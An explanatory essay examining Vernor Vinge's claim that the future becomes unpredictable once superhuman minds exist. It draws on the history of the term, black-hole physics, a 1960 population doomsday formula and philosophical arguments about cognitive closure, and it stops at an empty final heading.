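# Whether the future can be predicted once machines think thoughts that humans cannot

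## The claim, its origins and its premises

The technological singularity is the hypothetical future arrival of superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the event in the early 1980s. He argued that once such minds direct what happens, humans can no longer foresee the future, because their models stop working and they are not clever enough to find the right replacements. The singularity in this sense marks a prediction horizon, the time beyond which a given observer can no longer make useful predictions. Many people who expect superintelligence think Vinge was wrong about the horizon.

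### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" is older than the claim. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam described in a 1958 memorial article. By Ulam's account, they had discussed the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to approach some essential singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam recorded no argument for this. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect. In 2001 Vinge told the magazine *Locus* that von Neumann had also expected the situation to become unknowable; the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Ulam's sentence doesn't support that reading. He wrote that human affairs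 could not go on as they were, which is itself a prediction, and didn't mention what anyone could know.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge complained that Good did not go on to the disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But Good, too,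 did not claim that the future would become unpredictable, and he seems to have had a fairly definite picture of it.

That part of the idea grew out of a difficulty Vinge had in writing fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence and a direct link to a government database. Vinge then proposed a sequel about the first human whose intelligence was amplified in a similar way. John W. Campbell, the magazine's editor, turned it down. As Vinge later told it, Campbell wrote to him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story.

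Vernor Vinge recalls in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, that he first used the term "technological singularity" at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, where he told the audience that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He first wrote about the idea in print in January 1983, in a column for the popular science magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column he compared the event to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He added that the singularity already haunted science-fiction writers, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

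Vinge's fiction of the mid-1980s states the claim more exactly. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes Vinge's characters, who call the event a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" and add that those models are beyond human intelligence. Extrapolation often breaks down, and people usually find a better model. Vinge's further claim is that this time they would be unable to find one.

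Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection can work, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what-ifs" in their heads. Minds that run such simulations much faster still, he said, would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He again cited science fiction writers as evidence, saying they had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to beings other than humans.

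A novelist has to invent particular characters who do and say particular things, and has to make their reasons intelligible to a reader. A person could fail completely at that and still know a fair amount about the period, such as how much energy it uses or whether anyone is fighting over that energy. So the writers' trouble, which led Vinge to the wall, supports the modest conclusion that nobody can write the dialogue of superhuman minds, but Vinge drew the larger conclusion that nobody can predict the future once such minds exist.

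### Other claims that use the same word

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three things that people, including Vinge, meant by "the singularity". Verticality is a point at which technological progress becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human ones. Unpredictability is a point past which humans can foresee almost nothing. Vinge seemed to believe in all three. If machines overtook people at great speed but the results turned out to be quite predictable, it would be unclear whether a singularity had happened and Vinge had been wrong about it, or whether there had been no singularity. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but he still thought it unfortunate that some people had included Unpredictability in the definition, which makes true by definition a claim that should need an argument.

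Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made a similar division on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil |
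| Event horizon | Minds that surpass human ones will make a future different in kind from the past | To know what a superhuman mind would do, one must be at least as smart, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process races to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

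Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term. They include a shift to new forms of organisation and the moment when growth starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Sandberg agrees that the major groupings are accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon, and he credits the prediction horizon to Vinge.

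The mathematics of accelerating change shows how far it is from Vinge's claim. One growth law that Sandberg reviews is

$$X'(t) = g\,X(t)^{\varphi}$$

where $X$ is the stock of knowledge, $g$ is a positive constant, and $\varphi$ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. With $\varphi = 1$ growth is exponential and $X$ stays finite at every date. With $\varphi > 1$ it reaches infinity at a finite time, $t^* = X_0^{1-\varphi}/\big(g(\varphi-1)\big)$, where $X_0$ is the starting stock. Take $\varphi = 2$, a starting stock of 1 and $g = 0.1$ per year. The stock doubles in five years, doubles again in two and a half, and goes to infinity in year ten. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense, and hardly anyone believes in it literally. (Vinge said in 1998 that he had never meant anything would become infinite.) But whoever holds such a model has no lack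 of predictions. The model gives a date, and a value for every moment before it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong forms of the schools contradict each other. Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Someone who extends it to 2099 to predict the state of technology is claiming knowledge of a time that may be well after smarter-than-human machines arrive. The strong event-horizon claim is that nobody can have such knowledge. The strong intelligence-explosion claim conflicts with both, because it is a forecast that progress will outpace Moore's law after those machines arrive.

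The conflict begins only when superhuman intelligence arrives, though. Before then, someone who believes in the horizon can extrapolate as freely as anyone else, and Vinge did. In 1993 he concluded from the steady improvement of hardware that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He needed Kurzweil's sort of reasoning to estimate when the horizon would be reached, but he could not consistently use it to predict what would happen afterward.

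### The argument in steps

Vinge never wrote his argument out as a series of premises. Put together from his own texts and from Yudkowsky's summary of the event-horizon school, it runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence will arrive, and from then on it will steer events.
2. Humans cannot think the thoughts of a superintelligence (the comprehension premise).
3. Whoever cannot think a mind's thoughts cannot predict its actions (the action premise).
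4. Whoever cannot predict a mind's actions cannot predict their results (the outcome premise).
5. Therefore humans cannot predict the future after superintelligence arrives.

The comprehension premise and the action premise together imply that humans cannot predict what a superintelligence will do. The outcome premise implies that they cannot predict the results of its actions either. Premise 1 equates those results with all of later history, or with everything in it that matters. If a superintelligence steers only some events, the conclusion covers only those events. "Cannot predict" must also mean the same thing at every step. It is easy to shift from "cannot predict exactly", which is plausible for the moves of a stronger chess player, to "cannot predict at all", which the conclusion needs.

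Vinge gave some of the premises much more support than others. For the comprehension premise, he relied on a distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is better in some way that speed alone would not produce. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would produce any human insight. Only strong superhumanity supports the comprehension premise, because a machine that merely thinks like a human at a million times the speed still has thoughts of a kind that humans can think, even if nobody has the time to follow them all.

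The usual illustration of the action premise is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict its moves, one would have to play at its level. A careful form of this point, now called Vinge's Principle, is that one cannot predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since one would then be as smart as the agent in that domain. The premise extends beyond chess, and Hal Finney raised an early objection to it in a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). He observed that insects understand nothing about people but behave as if they had a serviceable model of them. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including humans, some of whom would have caught them, and lice and cockroaches do very well in human company. Finney concluded that humans might foresee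 some simple aspects of what far greater minds do without coming anywhere near their thoughts. His example shows that prediction doesn't always require comprehension, but the butterfly's success is crude and is a product of natural selection, so it doesn't show that people could do the same with a mind that none of their ancestors ever met.

Vinge barely argued for the outcome premise. In the 1993 essay, he described how strange the new minds would be, copying and merging pieces of themselves, and then moved directly to how strange the era would be. Perhaps he thought the step was too obvious to need defending.

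Some people dispute premise 1. Max More, a philosopher in the same circle, expected a "surge" and no singularity. He argued that even a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of its experiments, raise money and work with slower people and firms, so the old rules would not stop applying overnight. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that very intelligent machines would dominate human affairs, since they might not want to or be able to, or might settle in some niche that humans barely use. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for argument's sake that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has good evidence for the sustained, accelerating growth that would take them orders of magnitude further. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved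 drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law held only because the industry put in far more labour and money. Rapid growth also tends to flatten. A famous 1960 model had the human population reaching infinity by 2026, but population growth slowed. These are substantial reasons to doubt that superintelligence will come suddenly, and Thorstad's are also reasons to doubt that it will come at all if it requires runaway self-improvement. None of them addresses whether humans could predict a superintelligence that did arrive and take charge, so someone can grant premise 1 for argument's sake and still ask whether the conclusion follows.

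### How much Vinge was claiming

People have defended claims of very different strength under his name. The strong claim is that nobody can know anything in advance about the world after the singularity. The moderate claim is that this world is much less predictable than the future was in the past, and unpredictable in a different way. The narrow claim is that nobody can reliably predict the particular actions of a superintelligence, even if they can predict other things.

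The narrow claim needs only the comprehension premise and the action premise. The strong claim also needs the outcome premise to hold without exception. The moderate claim is a comparison, so it can be true despite many exceptions to every premise. A single successful forecast about the period after machines begin to think thoughts that humans cannot would therefore refute the strong claim but not the others.

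The wording of 1983 and 1993 makes the strong claim, that nothing can be known about the later world, and this version spread. Brand noticed in 1999 that people had begun to treat whatever lay some decades off as "not just unknown, but unknowable". But Vinge did not keep to the strong claim even in the 1993 essay. He expected the later world to have extremely high-bandwidth networks as a central feature and plenty of niches for automation at about the human level, and he considered the physical extinction of humanity a real possibility. He also told readers that their "best guesses about the post-Singularity world" would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

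The economist Robin Hanson pressed Vinge on this in 1998. On 16 September, in the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Vinge reduced his position to a moderate claim with two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for some time, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this claim did not restrict what the later world would be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting he had no business doing so. Hanson replied within the hour, with some exasperation, that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

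Hanson had a point about how little was left to test. Vinge offered no measure of "less understandable" and named no feature of the future that would become impossible to foresee. Still, "qualitatively" adds something to the claim, as an example from his Lightspeed interview shows. Mark Twain, brought into the twenty-first century, would have foreseen little of it, but he could catch up in a day or two if someone explained it to him, whereas a goldfish never could. On Vinge's view, the future after the singularity, unlike earlier ones, would remain inexplicable to ordinary humans even once they were living in it, which makes his claim more specific than "big changes". This claim is about understanding, and it needs the action premise to support a conclusion about prediction.

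Vinge also conceded a point that week to Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, who had argued that the singularity is a horizon that recedes as people approach it and grow more capable. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would properly see it that way. A friend in robotics had once told him, more cheerfully, that the future is intelligible to those whose own intelligence keeps rising, and that he intended to be one of them. The limit is therefore relative to the observer, here an unenhanced human. Vinge kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggested to him the technological changes of the past, which the human mind was flexible enough to absorb. He expected this change to be more like the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. He also doubted that people who became greater than human would still be the same people in any useful sense. He noted that a child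 encompasses the embryo it grew from, but few people would describe the child as an embryo that had moved its horizon.

In written replies to his critics that year, he said he still found the mild form of the original claim very credible. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for the strong form. His intuition still favoured it, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the part of a superhuman mind that makes decisions is not much deeper than a human's, and the mind's power comes from a far richer organisation underneath.

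## What the black hole comparison shows and where it fails

Vinge took the word "singularity" from physicists, who had taken it from mathematicians. In mathematics it means a point where a function stops being defined or well-behaved, in the simplest case because its value becomes infinite. For example, the function $1/x$ has a singularity at zero. Its value is ten when $x$ is a tenth and a million when $x$ is a millionth, and it has no value when $x$ is zero. A singularity like this raises a question about the world only when someone uses the function to describe something real.

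### A population that did not become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. They assumed that people who can communicate help one another to thrive, so a larger population grows faster per head. This gives the growth law from the previous section with $\varphi$ close to 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left before $N$ becomes infinite, which happens at $t = 2026.87$, or 13 November 2026. The typical error over nearly two thousand years of data was only about 7 percent.

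| Year | Formula | Actual population (United Nations estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people. The real number is about 8.3 billion.

For decades the formula, if anything, underestimated the population. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, about halfway from the formula's publication to its doomsday. The growth rate gave a better warning that the formula would fail. The formula requires the population to grow by $0.99/(2026.87 - t)$ a year, which comes to 2.5 percent in 1987. The real rate that year was about 1.8 percent, below its peak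 in the 1960s, so the mechanism behind the totals had already stopped working while the totals themselves still seemed to fit. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the curve against later data and dates the point when humanity "averted" doomsday to around 2000.

The formula contains no limit on growth. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds one of the kind Pierre Verhulst proposed in the nineteenth century, and the corrected curve fits the data reasonably well without any doomsday date. The infinity was therefore a sign that the original formula had left something out. Nobody could use that formula to predict what November 2026 would be like, but that did not make the month unknowable. In 1990 the United Nations, using models in which birth rates fall, projected about 8.5 billion people for 2025.

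### The centre and the horizon

A black hole is a region of space and time from which nothing, not even light, can escape. The simplest kind has mass but no spin or electric charge. Its boundary is the event horizon, which lies at the Schwarzschild radius

$$r_s = \frac{2GM}{c^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass and $c$ the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, $r_s$ is about three kilometres. A flash of light from just outside the horizon can get away, but one from just inside can't.

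The singularity is at the centre. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and a falling person feels the curvature as a tidal force, a difference between the pull on the head and the pull on the feet. One standard measure of the curvature at radius $r$ is

$$K = \frac{12\,r_s^2}{r^6}$$

At the horizon, where $r = r_s$, this equals $12/r_s^4$, which is finite. It is also small for a large black hole, because multiplying the mass by ten divides the curvature at the horizon by ten thousand. At a tenth of the horizon's radius, the curvature is a million times greater than at the horizon, and at $r = 0$ it is infinite.

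Physicists disagree about how to define a singularity in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the most widely accepted criterion counts a spacetime as singular if it contains a path that ends and cannot be extended, whether or not the curvature becomes infinite. Someone who fell into a black hole along such a path would reach its end after a finite time by their own watch, and general relativity does not describe what happens to them next.

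Nothing of the kind happens at the horizon, although for a long time it seemed to. The usual equations for a black hole also contain an infinity at $r_s$. According to LibreTexts, an open physics textbook, Arthur Eddington found a change of coordinates in 1924 that removed part of the infinity, and another change, which it dates to 1958, removed the rest. It was an artefact of the coordinates, like the way all lines of longitude meet at the North Pole although the ice there is perfectly ordinary. A person who falls through the horizon may notice nothing special about the surroundings. (If the black hole is small, the tidal force may have killed them on the way.)

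Accounts of Vinge's idea often confuse a black hole's event horizon with its centre. The Long Now Foundation's explanation of the metaphor mentions both within two sentences, then quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, in ArtsJournal, has Vinge comparing the event to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", although the singularity is at the centre. The confusion is understandable, because Vinge's wording draws on both. His models that "must be discarded" belong at the centre, and his "opaque wall" sounds like the horizon. But these are different kinds of ignorance, because general relativity gives no answer at the centre, while at the horizon it gives answers that people outside can't check.

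### What follows if the singularity is like a horizon

Physicists can't see past a black hole's event horizon, but they can still predict what happens inside until somewhere close to the centre. For example, general relativity gives the longest time that anyone could last between the horizon and the centre, which is $\pi GM/c^3$. For a black hole of about four million solar masses, like the one in the middle of the Milky Way, this is roughly a minute.

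Forecasters cannot observe the future, whether it is next Tuesday or the year 2100. People can say a good deal about next Tuesday because they have models that work. A horizon in the physicist's sense blocks observation, so it adds no obstacle to the ones forecasters already face. If the black hole comparison teaches anything about the limits of prediction, the lesson has to come from the black hole's centre.

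People who doubt Vinge can also take the black hole comparison too far. From outside a black hole, physicists know its mass, spin and charge and can predict its effects on everything around it. If the Sun became a black hole of the same mass, the Earth would keep its orbit. This is poor evidence that humans could know the large features of a world run by superintelligence while knowing nothing of its thoughts, though perhaps they could. Physicists can ignore the interior because theorems in general relativity show that, once a black hole has settled down, its outside depends only on those three numbers. Nobody has a theorem like that about minds. And if a superintelligence steers events, as Vinge assumes in his first premise, then its thoughts greatly affect the world around it.

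Nobody can stay outside the future the way most of the universe stays outside any given black hole. If the comparison is to the event horizon, humanity is therefore like a person falling in, who crosses it without noticing and cannot come back.

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be (Altman, 2025). Fortune (2025) took "event horizon" to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman used the comparison to say that there is no way back and that the crossing feels like nothing, but not that the future is unpredictable, since he went straight on to say that superintelligence was close and that AI would contribute to the world in many ways.

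An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which no signal will ever escape, so its position depends on what happens later, including how much more matter falls in. A traveller cannot tell from any local measurement that they have crossed it, so anyone who announces a crossing is making a forecast. Altman's claim that people have crossed one amounts to a forecast that nothing will stop or reverse the takeoff. If people could still stop it, they have not yet crossed the horizon.

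### What follows if it is like the centre

The centre of a black hole is closer to what Vinge had in mind. In a 1998 reply to the Australian writer Damien Broderick, he said that he had partly wanted to convey a prediction horizon. He used the metaphor to mean that a "smooth simple model fails" at some point and people need a more complicated one. He did not mean an infinity, and he thought that suggesting one was probably the name's greatest weakness.

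That is a sensible account of what singularities usually mean in science, and the population formula fits it exactly. So does another comparison that Vinge drew. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge likened the event to the shock in a compressible flow, which moves closer as the flow accelerates through the critical speed. Aerodynamics has a well-known infinity at that speed. By the simplest theory of thin wings, the pressures on a wing grow in proportion to

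$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - m^2}}$$

where $m$ is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The factor is 1.15 at half the speed of sound, 2.3 at nine-tenths of it, and infinite at the speed of sound itself. Pilots have been flying through that speed since 1947. The simple theory ignores effects that become important near $m = 1$, and engineers use a more complicated one there.

Many physicists likewise take the infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole as a sign that general relativity no longer holds there, and they hope that a quantum theory of gravity will describe what happens instead. Wikipedia's *Gravitational singularity* describes some candidates. In loop quantum gravity, the curvature at the centre is large but finite. In the fuzzball model, which comes from string theory, a black hole need not have a singularity or even an event horizon. Nobody has confirmed any of these,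 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some researchers accept singularities as a surprising but consistent feature of the world.

The comparison supports part of what Vinge said, because it gives a good reason to distrust existing models. A model can fit two thousand years of data and still depend on a condition that is about to end. Nearly all the trends people use to think about the future come from a history in which humans did the inventing and made the decisions. If machines that are much better at both take over, forecasters lose their main reason for expecting those trends to continue, even if every trend has held so far.

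The black hole comparison doesn't support Vinge's further claim that the replacement models would be beyond human intelligence. A singularity in a theory shows that the theory is wrong or incomplete at that point, but it doesn't show who will be able to correct it. In the wing example, humans found the infinity and then worked out a better theory. Physicists are still looking for a better theory of black holes, and few of them think the delay is because the answer is too hard for humans to understand.

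### Hawking's breakdown of predictability

Hawking argued that black holes prevent prediction for a reason that no better theory could remove. In *Particle Creation by Black Holes*, Hawking (1975) had already calculated that a black hole emits particles as if it were a hot body, with a temperature that rises as its mass falls. The emission reduces its mass, so the black hole shrinks and finally disappears. Any black hole that formed in the early universe with a mass of less than about $10^{15}$ grams would have disappeared by now.

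In August 1975 Hawking submitted a paper titled "The Breakdown of Physics in Gravitational Collapse". It appeared fifteen months later with "Predictability" in place of "Physics". Hawking (1976) argued that if two stars made of quite different things collapse into black holes of the same mass, spin and charge, an outside observer has only those three numbers to go on. The radiation from each black hole also depends only on those numbers, because a black hole emits, with equal probability, every configuration of particles compatible with the observer's limited knowledge. Hawking called this a "principle of ignorance". When both black holes have evaporated, only the radiation remains, and nobody can tell from it which star was which.

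This conflicts with ordinary quantum mechanics, where a complete description of an isolated system, called a pure state, always develops into another complete description. Measurements still have uncertain results, but no information about the system disappears. In Hawking's account, a pure state develops into a mixed state, a range of possible states with a probability attached to each. He insisted that this was a fundamental limit on predicting the future, additional to the uncertainty principle, and not just a result of not knowing the correct theory. Hawking (1982) again described it as a new level of unpredictability in physics in *The Unpredictability of Quantum Gravity*.

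Hawking's result comes closer to the strong claim than any other in physics, but still falls far short of it. His calculation gives a probability for every outcome, along with the black hole's temperature and an estimate of its lifetime, so an observer can know a lot about the black hole as a whole while missing many details. His limit also applies equally to every observer. A superintelligence would be no better than a human at working out which star had fallen in. Vinge's limit, by contrast, comes from a difference in intelligence and would disappear for anyone intelligent enough.

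Physicists also dispute Hawking's claim that black holes destroy information. In *Black Hole Information*, Page (1993) reviewed the main possibilities: the information is lost, stays in a remnant of the black hole, or escapes in the radiation. Hawking changed his mind in 2004. In *Information Loss*, Unruh and Wald (2017) still found that semiclassical arguments, which treat matter as quantum and spacetime as classical, strongly suggest loss. Calculations since 2019 have strengthened the case that the information gets out, though physicists do not agree on how. So even the best physical example of a limit that no theory could remove may only be a limit of the semiclassical approximation.

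### Whose horizon, and whether it is a wall

A prediction horizon depends on who is predicting and when, whereas a black hole's event horizon is in the same place for everyone who stays outside. Nick Bostrom (1997) made this objection before Vinge's exchange with his critics, in a mailing-list reply headed *Re: Black Goo*. Another writer had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom pointed out that on this definition the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if everything else about it happened on schedule, including the explosion of computing power and the immensely accelerated change. He suggested calling this point "the horizon" instead, hoping the new name would make people less likely to use it as an excuse to close their minds.

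Alexander Chislenko, one of the critics of 1998, preferred "Concept Horizon" for a similar reason. The phrase implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a moving position. He thought most people had already reached the horizon, because the development of civilisation depended on an interplay of ideas and technologies that nobody could adequately model. A future with more and smarter machines would confuse most people about as much as the present did. He added that large research groups might eventually model the whole system better than any individual could.

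If Chislenko is right, people already live on the wrong side of a horizon. Vinge's contrast between Mark Twain and the goldfish answers this, though, because someone confused by the modern economy can still learn from an explanation, as Twain could and a goldfish could not. A limit can also be real even if it depends on the observer. All unenhanced humans might share the same horizon, which would give them good reason to call it "the" horizon. Bostrom argues that they would have to establish this by trying to make predictions and failing, rather than by definition.

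In *Re: The Singularity*, a message of July 1998, Robin Hanson (1998) observed that predicting at time $A$ what will happen at a later time $B$ always gets harder as $B - A$ grows. Believers in the singularity also claim that there is a special time $S$, and that prediction becomes harder by an extra amount whenever $S$ falls between $A$ and $B$. Hanson wanted an argument for the extra amount and complained that he kept getting reminders that prediction is hard. In his published comments on Vinge that year, he wrote that he saw no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict.

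The difference between fog and a wall is clearest in short forecasts. A forecast made the day before superintelligence arrives about the day after should be about as good as any other two-day forecast if there is only fog, but no better than one made a century earlier if there is a wall. A literal wall is hard to believe in, because the mountains and most of the buildings would presumably still be there the next day.

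Fog can look much like a wall, however, if change accelerates. Suppose that forecasters can always see about five doublings ahead, and that each doubling takes half the time left before November 2026, as in the population formula. Five doublings then cover about 97 percent of the remaining time. In 1960 such forecasters could have seen as far as late 2024, and in 2000 as far as early 2026. They could never see past November 2026, so they would keep reporting a wall there, even though each doubling was no harder to see through than the one before. Vinge's science-fiction writers may have been in this position. But the effect lasts only while growth follows a curve that runs to infinity. When growth slows, as the population's did, forecasters can see past the date.

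So acceleration can explain why the future looks walled off even if there is no wall. Hanson's opponent on the list defended a real wall by arguing that beings whose actions humans could predict would be no different from wind-up toys. Hanson replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. A real wall would exist only if superhuman minds had thoughts that no human could follow, however slowly someone explained them.

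## Are there thoughts that humans could not think?

The comprehension premise is that humans cannot think the thoughts of a superintelligence. "Cannot" may refer to any of four obstacles, which differ in what it would take to remove them.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The thought takes too long to follow | Retracing by hand what a computer does in a second | More time or a faster brain |
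| It has too many parts to hold in mind | The complete design of an airliner | More memory, or notes and colleagues |
| It rests on facts the person lacks | A plan that depends on a secret password | Someone passing on the facts |
| It consists of concepts the person cannot form | Prime numbers, for a dog | A different kind of mind |

Only the inability to form the concepts is cognitive closure, a limit that a kind of mind has by nature. The other obstacles can still be enormous. A high-end AI chip performs roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second. Someone who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to retrace one second of the chip's work, even though every step would be school arithmetic. As for size, Damien Sullivan, one of Vinge's 1998 critics, remarked in the exchange among Finney and colleagues that he already heard people say no one person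 could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel.

Lacking facts is also different from being unable to think a thought. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody on Earth can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could an alien in the same place, however clever. They count something as closed to humans only if the limit lies in the human mind, holds in principle, and is complete.

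Vinge's claim requires closure in this sense. He argued that the later world would stay inexplicable to ordinary humans even if someone explained it to them. An explainer can supply missing facts, break a large idea into parts and slow down, so ignorance, size or speed alone would not make that world inexplicable.

### The case for closed thoughts

The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* gave the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey can grasp some properties that a rat cannot, but it presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, even though electrons exist. McGinn concluded that nothing in the idea of reality guarantees that humans can grasp all of it.

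McGinn illustrated this with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Such a mind could never think of atoms or explain anything that depends on them. If it noticed that the physical world needed explaining, it would be permanently baffled. McGinn believed that humans are in this position with consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the brain must explain why brains are conscious, but that people find this property neither by looking inward nor by studying the brain, and have no way to form a concept of it. He admitted that the long failure to solve the problem was suggestive but "scarcely conclusive".

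The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a more general limit known as epistemic boundedness. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he held that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of a mind without such bounds as incoherent.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel asked readers to imagine a species whose adults all have a mental age of nine. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, would be as true in their world as in ours, but no member of the species could ever understand them. A philosopher among them who argued that nothing could exist beyond what they could conceive would be wrong. Nagel thought humans might be similarly limited compared with some higher beings.

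Evolutionary arguments are less helpful, because people have used them on both sides. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that natural selection did not favor an ability to understand the universe at large, since human ancestors could reproduce without it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher replied, in effect, that intelligence could only have evolved in an intelligible world. Humans discovered quantum mechanics even though their ancestors didn't need it to survive, so the needs of survival are a poor guide to the limits of human understanding.

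Fodor's and Nagel's arguments make it quite likely that humans cannot grasp some truths. But Fodor's limit applies to every finite mind, including a superintelligence, so it doesn't establish the comprehension premise. Vinge also needs to show that a superintelligence would have concepts beyond the human ones and would use them in deciding what to do. A superintelligence might know truths about consciousness that no human could grasp and still build power stations for reasons any engineer could follow.

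Nobody can settle the matter by giving an example of a thought that humans cannot think. In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn considers questions that people can only half ask. He cannot give an example of one because he would have to state it properly. People who could only half ask a question would suppose they were more or less on the right track, like a child who asks when dreaming becomes waking. The lack of clear examples is therefore weak evidence that humans can think every thought, but it also leaves those who disagree with little to point to except bafflement.

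### Bafflement is weak evidence

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confused representational closure, where people can never arrive at a true theory of something, with psychological closure, where they can never intuitively grasp the theory even if they have it. McGinn concluded that the true theory of consciousness was out of reach, but his evidence is that people's heads spin when they think about consciousness, which suggests psychological closure at most.

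Quantum mechanics shows how far apart the two can be. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, and many of them say that it makes no intuitive sense. Boudry and colleagues give the simpler example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. An $n$-dimensional cube has

$$2^{\,n-k}\binom{n}{k}$$

parts of dimension $k$. For an ordinary cube, with $n = 3$, this gives 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. For a tesseract, with $n = 4$, it gives 16 corners, 32 edges, 24 square faces and 8 cubes. Mathematicians probably can't picture a tesseract the way they picture a cube, but anyone who knows the formula can count its edges.

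Representational closure is the kind that matters to a forecaster, who needs a theory that gives the right answers, even if it doesn't feel like it makes sense. If superhuman thoughts were only as strange as quantum mechanics, people might still have an excellent theory of them. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails to show that humans can't find a true theory of everything, not that humans can find one.

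### The goldfish

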